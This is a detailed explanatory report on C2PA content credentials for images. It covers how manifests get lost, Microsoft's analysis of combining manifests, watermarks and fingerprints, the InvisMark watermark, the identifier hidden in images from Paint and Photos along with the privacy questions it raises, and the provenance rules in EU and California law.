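Some deceptions succeed even when the cryptography works correctly. Young and colleagues call attacks that make a real photograph look synthetic or an AI image look real "reversals".

In the first scenario, someone wants to discredit a real photograph and uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit. The tool correctly signs a statement that AI modified the picture. The manifest is valid and every statement in it is true, but if a website shows only a label such as "AI-generated or modified", viewers may dismiss the whole photograph as fake.

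Young and colleagues recommend that validators show a small copy of the original and mark the edited area, so viewers can judge whether the change matters. Validators can do this only if the manifest contains that information, and Microsoft does not list the edited area among its Azure manifest fields.

In the second scenario, an attacker gives an AI image a false record that a camera took it, and signs the record with a stolen certificate. The hash and signature match, so the image passes unless the validator has information about the theft. Young and colleagues rely on an up-to-date list of trusted signers to catch this, but the Nikon case shows that a validator can still accept a certificate months after its owner revoked it.

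Microsoft's signature does not protect against tampering in this scenario. A validator checks the manifest currently attached to the file, so if the attacker has replaced Microsoft's manifest, the result may show no sign that Microsoft's tools made the picture.

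## When the manifest is missing

A manifest is stored alongside the picture data, in a part of the file that most image software ignores. Many ordinary programs copy only the picture and lose the manifest, without anyone intending to hide anything.

### How a manifest gets lost

A screenshot doesn't include the manifest, and software without C2PA support, such as the Pillow image library, drops it when re-encoding an image. An upload can involve several re-encodings, because a website may create a thumbnail, a version for phones and another for large screens. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *TrustMark FAQ*, a guide to one of Adobe's watermarks, warns that platforms without C2PA support can accidentally remove the metadata.

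Software that keeps the manifest but changes the picture causes an "invalid" result instead, because the hash no longer matches.

A validator gives the same "no manifest" result for a Bing image that has lost its manifest, a picture from an AI generator that never attaches one, and a photograph from an ordinary camera. Young and colleagues expect people to become more suspicious of media without provenance as credentials spread. They are concerned about genuine recordings of human rights abuses made by people who had no provenance tools.

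### How few images have one

IPTC's Metawatch project collects images from websites and checks them for manifests. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* lists 15 manifests in 6,845 images, or 0.22%, as of 1 July 2026. Nearly all the sites with manifests are news outlets, such as The Kathmandu Post and The Astana Times, but four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own site. OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three, the design company Canva two and Microsoft none.

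Thirteen of the manifests were valid, and one had an expired certificate. The last belonged to an image that had changed after signing. IPTC says this typically happens when a content delivery network, which stores and serves files for websites, re-encodes a picture.

This count measures how rare manifests are on the sampled sites, not how often they get lost, because most of the other 6,830 images probably never had one. The count rose from four in May to 15 in mid-June, but the sample grew too, and six weeks is a short time for judging a trend.

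Measuring how often a platform removes manifests requires images that had one before upload. An organisation that depends on a particular platform can test it by uploading an Azure image that has just passed validation, then downloading the published copy and checking it again. LinkedIn needs the same test, even though Microsoft owns it. The result applies only to that platform on that date, and the platform may treat an image in a post differently from one in a message.

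### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA illustrates how a manifest can be recovered with a hypothetical example. Alice publishes a photograph of a damaged monument with both a manifest and an invisible watermark. Mallory posts a screenshot of it as part of a fake-news campaign. Some of the platforms that carry the screenshot strip manifests, but the watermark survives. Bob's browser detects the watermark, recognises the watermarking method from a public list and shows a Content Credentials pin on the picture. When he clicks it, the browser fetches Alice's manifest.

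This works only if somebody has saved a copy of the manifest in a database, called a manifest store, under the identifier in the watermark. Bob's browser also needs a working decoder and the address of the right store.

C2PA's list of methods has included InvisMark, a Microsoft watermark for images and video, since October 2025. The entry links to a research paper but, unlike some smaller companies' entries, gives no lookup service. A browser could therefore recognise InvisMark from the list but not learn where to send the identifier. Microsoft may have a private manifest store that its own checker could use. Young and colleagues say that best practice for manifest stores still needs research, including whether to combine different companies' stores centrally or keep them decentralised.

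### Microsoft's analysis of 60 combinations

A checker may find a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint that agree, find only some of them, or find that they conflict. Young and colleagues worked out how much confidence each combination deserves. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a secure cloud service makes and signs the image, applies all three methods and keeps linked databases of manifests, watermark identifiers and fingerprints.

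They allowed three results for the manifest: present with a matching hash, present with a mismatch, or absent. The watermark and the fingerprint could each give five results, including a failed lookup. Multiplying these gives 75 combinations, of which the researchers counted 60 as possible given known attacks and errors. Only 20 of the 60 gave high confidence that the file was the one the signer had signed and that the signer's statements were unchanged. All 20 depended on one of two routes:

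1. The manifest is still in the file, its signature and certificate pass, and its hash matches.
2. The watermark leads to a manifest in the store, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

Some combinations are much more common than others, so the figures don't mean that a third of images can be checked with high confidence. Young and colleagues expect most files to show no usable evidence until C2PA is more widespread. They also expect the most capable attackers, such as states, to be able to defeat all three methods.

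The second route requires a matching hash because a watermark is designed to survive changes to the picture, including dishonest ones. Suppose Microsoft watermarked its AI picture of people farming a corn field, and someone painted a flood over the corn. The watermark might still lead to Microsoft's manifest, which describes a picture without a flood. The mismatched hash would show that the file had changed, but routine re-encoding would cause the same mismatch.

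Mallory's screenshot would also fail under this rule, because its data differ from those of the file Alice signed. Alice's manifest could still help Bob find the original, but he would have to compare the pictures himself. The second route therefore works mainly when software has removed the manifest and left the rest of the hashed data intact. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the study, says that linked watermarks allow high-confidence checks on "a broader volume" of media. That is correct, but the gain excludes screenshots and re-encoded uploads, which account for much of the problem.

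C2PA's example and Microsoft's researchers also differ on what Bob should see. In the example, his browser puts a pin on the screenshot. Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results, and that companies let forensic investigators see the weaker ones. Investigators could use a recovered manifest as a lead, but a member of the public might think the pin confirms that the screenshot is genuine.

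### InvisMark and the Azure watermark

Microsoft introduced invisible watermarks in Azure OpenAI as a preview in 2024, but only for images from DALL-E, which it has since retired from the service. Microsoft documents three fields for Azure manifests, and none of them is a watermark identifier. Images from the newer GPT-image models may lack a watermark.

*InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermarking method from Microsoft's Responsible AI group but does not name a product that uses it. One neural network turns the identifier into a faint pattern and adds it to the picture, and a second network reads the identifier back. The researchers trained both networks on 100,000 DALL-E 3 images. In the last stage, they distorted the images, and every 200 steps they selected the two kinds of distortion that damaged the watermark most and trained against those.

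They then tested 100-bit watermarks on 900 DALL-E 3 images and 900 other high-resolution images. The watermarked pictures had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of closeness to the original) of about 51 decibels, compared with 37 to 43 for four rival methods. That corresponds to a typical change of about 0.7 on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255. A few pictures still had faint visible marks in plain areas such as clear skies.

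The decoder read at least 97% of the bits correctly after every distortion in the test, including JPEG compression, rotation by up to 10 degrees and cropping. Random guessing would give 50%. But 97% is not enough for a database lookup, where one wrong bit can return the wrong record or none. If each bit of a 128-bit identifier independently had a 97.7% chance of being right, only about 5% of identifiers would be read without error.

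Xu and colleagues therefore used a longer, 256-bit watermark, with 128 bits for the identifier and the rest for error correction. The decoder then recovered the whole identifier from at least 92.7% of images under every distortion. The lowest rate was for DALL-E 3 images after JPEG compression, where the decoder had read 97.7% of the individual bits correctly.

Deliberate attacks were more successful. In a small 2024 test, the researchers erased the watermark, but only by visibly damaging the picture. Young and colleagues cite later research that removed other watermarks almost perfectly with very little damage, so visible damage can't be relied on to deter attackers.

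Xu and colleagues worry more about forgery than removal, since a missing watermark doesn't make a picture look authentic. They copied the watermark from one picture to an unrelated one, and the decoder still read 97.6% of the bits. A lookup could then return a genuine manifest for the wrong picture. They propose storing a fingerprint of the original in the manifest and rejecting any picture that doesn't resemble it. This would catch a watermark moved to an unrelated scene, but it might miss a small change that matters, because the fingerprint would still match after small edits.

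### The identifier in Paint and Photos

The most detailed public account of a watermark in a Microsoft product comes from Li, a software developer who reverse-engineered Paint and Photos in August 2026. When Paint sends a prompt to Microsoft for moderation, the server returns a revised prompt and a GUID, a 16-byte unique identifier. Paint generates the picture and hides the GUID in its pixels. If this step fails, Paint reports an error and withholds the picture. Photos only logs the error and still returns the picture, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content*.

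The hidden message is slightly longer than the GUID:

| Part | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 1 byte | Always the same value, hexadecimal 4c |
| GUID | 16 bytes | The identifier from Microsoft's server |
| Check byte | 1 byte | The sum of the 16 GUID bytes, modulo 256 |

That makes 18 bytes, or 144 bits. "Modulo 256" means the remainder after division by 256. If the 16 bytes of a GUID add up to 2,000, for example, the check byte is 208, because 256 goes into 2,000 seven times with 208 left over. A decoder that misreads one byte of the GUID gets a different sum and can reject the result. The check byte can't repair the error, and it doesn't protect against forgery because anyone can calculate it. For reliability, the software has to place every bit in the picture at least three times, or at least 432 placements in total.

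The manifest captured from Paint, which contains the same GUID, lists InvisMark as the watermarking method, according to CyberInsider. If a store held a copy of that manifest under the GUID, the watermark could lead back to that copy, as in C2PA's example. Li's analysis does not show that Microsoft operates such a store.

The accuracy figures for InvisMark may not apply to Paint, since Microsoft may use the name for several designs. The research version has a 256-bit message with error correction, whereas Li found 144 bits with a simple sum in Paint. Li also describes an encoder that trims the picture's dimensions to multiples of eight and counts how often it has placed each bit, which doesn't resemble the neural network in the paper.

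The hidden watermark is separate from the optional Copilot logo in the corner of a picture, and turning off the logo in Paint does not turn off the GUID. Microsoft also offers the logo for Designer images. Li examined only Paint and Photos, whose code is not evidence of what Bing Image Creator or Designer puts in the pixels.

### Whether the identifier can be traced to a person

Office Watch makes the strongest privacy complaint in *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* (August 2026), which tells readers to treat every AI image from Paint and Photos as if it had their name on it. Office Watch is concerned about people who post political images anonymously or send pictures to a news tip line. It asks Microsoft to say how long it keeps records that link prompts to GUIDs, and who can search them.

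Li showed that a Microsoft server issues the GUID together with the moderated prompt. To trace a picture to a person, someone would also need a Microsoft record that links the GUID to the request and identifies the account or device, if Microsoft keeps one. Office Watch calls the GUID a "per user tracking tag", but CyberInsider describes it as apparently unique to one generation, in which case two pictures by the same person would have different GUIDs.

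The inference is still reasonable. Office Watch notes that Paint's image generator requires a Microsoft account, and that Microsoft's support page says the company collects user and device identifiers with prompts to prevent abuse. It also reports that Paint sends each new prompt with an identifier from the previous one, which lets Microsoft connect the prompts in a session. Microsoft therefore appears to have the information needed to make the link. It is unknown whether Microsoft stores the GUID with that information, or for how long.

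*Microsoft AI watermarks in Paint and Photos are linked to user IDs*, a forum post by nicolaasjan, presents the link as a fact in its headline. The news article it reproduces says only that Microsoft could identify users "in theory" if it associates prompts with them. The article compares the watermark to the tracking that laser printer makers once built into their machines, which alarmed privacy advocates when it became known.

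Neither CyberInsider nor Tom's Hardware reports a reply from Microsoft. Microsoft discloses the online moderation and the Content Credentials in its documentation. According to Office Watch, the documentation does not say that the manifest contains a unique identifier, that the pixels contain the same identifier, or that the moderation server issues it.

A unique identifier has a legitimate use, since a watermark can't lead to the right manifest without one. But the identifier doesn't obviously need to come from the server that reads the prompt. Paint could generate a random GUID after moderation and register it only with the manifest, making it harder to connect a picture with a prompt. Microsoft could answer much of the criticism by explaining its choice and publishing how long it keeps the records.

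### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI, as far as is technically feasible, to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format so that software can detect them as AI-generated or manipulated. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Tom's Hardware notes that Article 50 does not require an identifier for each prompt, so Paint's GUID goes beyond the legal minimum.

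California's AI Transparency Act is more specific. Young and colleagues set out its duties as they stood in January 2026, when the legislature was still amending it:

- **From August 2026**, AI providers must offer users a visible label and put a hidden disclosure in all AI-generated or altered content. The disclosure includes the provider's name, the version of the AI system and the creation date. Providers must also offer a public detection tool.
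- **From January 2027**, large online platforms must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show it to users and, where technically feasible, keep it. Sites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer ones that lack the required disclosures.
- **From January 2028**, makers of new cameras and other recording devices sold in California must give users the option of adding provenance data.

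The documented Azure value, "Azure OpenAI ImageGen", may not meet the version requirement because it doesn't identify the exact model. A business that relies on Microsoft's manifest for compliance should check whether its files contain a more exact version elsewhere.

The 2027 duty would require platforms to keep the manifest data that many now discard. LinkedIn would presumably have to comply if it meets the law's definition of a large platform.

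Young and colleagues at Microsoft also object to the Californian law's requirement that both the visible and the hidden disclosure be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". They argue that a novice can remove a visible label and a skilled attacker can remove even the best invisible watermark. Microsoft has an interest in weaker requirements, but the research they cite on watermark removal supports their argument. The law requires permanence only "to the extent technically feasible", which may excuse providers from doing the impossible but leaves them unsure how strong a watermark has to be. Young and colleagues would rather have lawmakers start with methods that are ready for wide use and raise the requirements as the technology improves.

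They also object to the rule that platforms must show data from any widely adopted standard, which could include unsigned Exif and IPTC metadata. If a platform displayed a forged camera date next to a signed Microsoft manifest without distinguishing between them, the two would appear equally authoritative.
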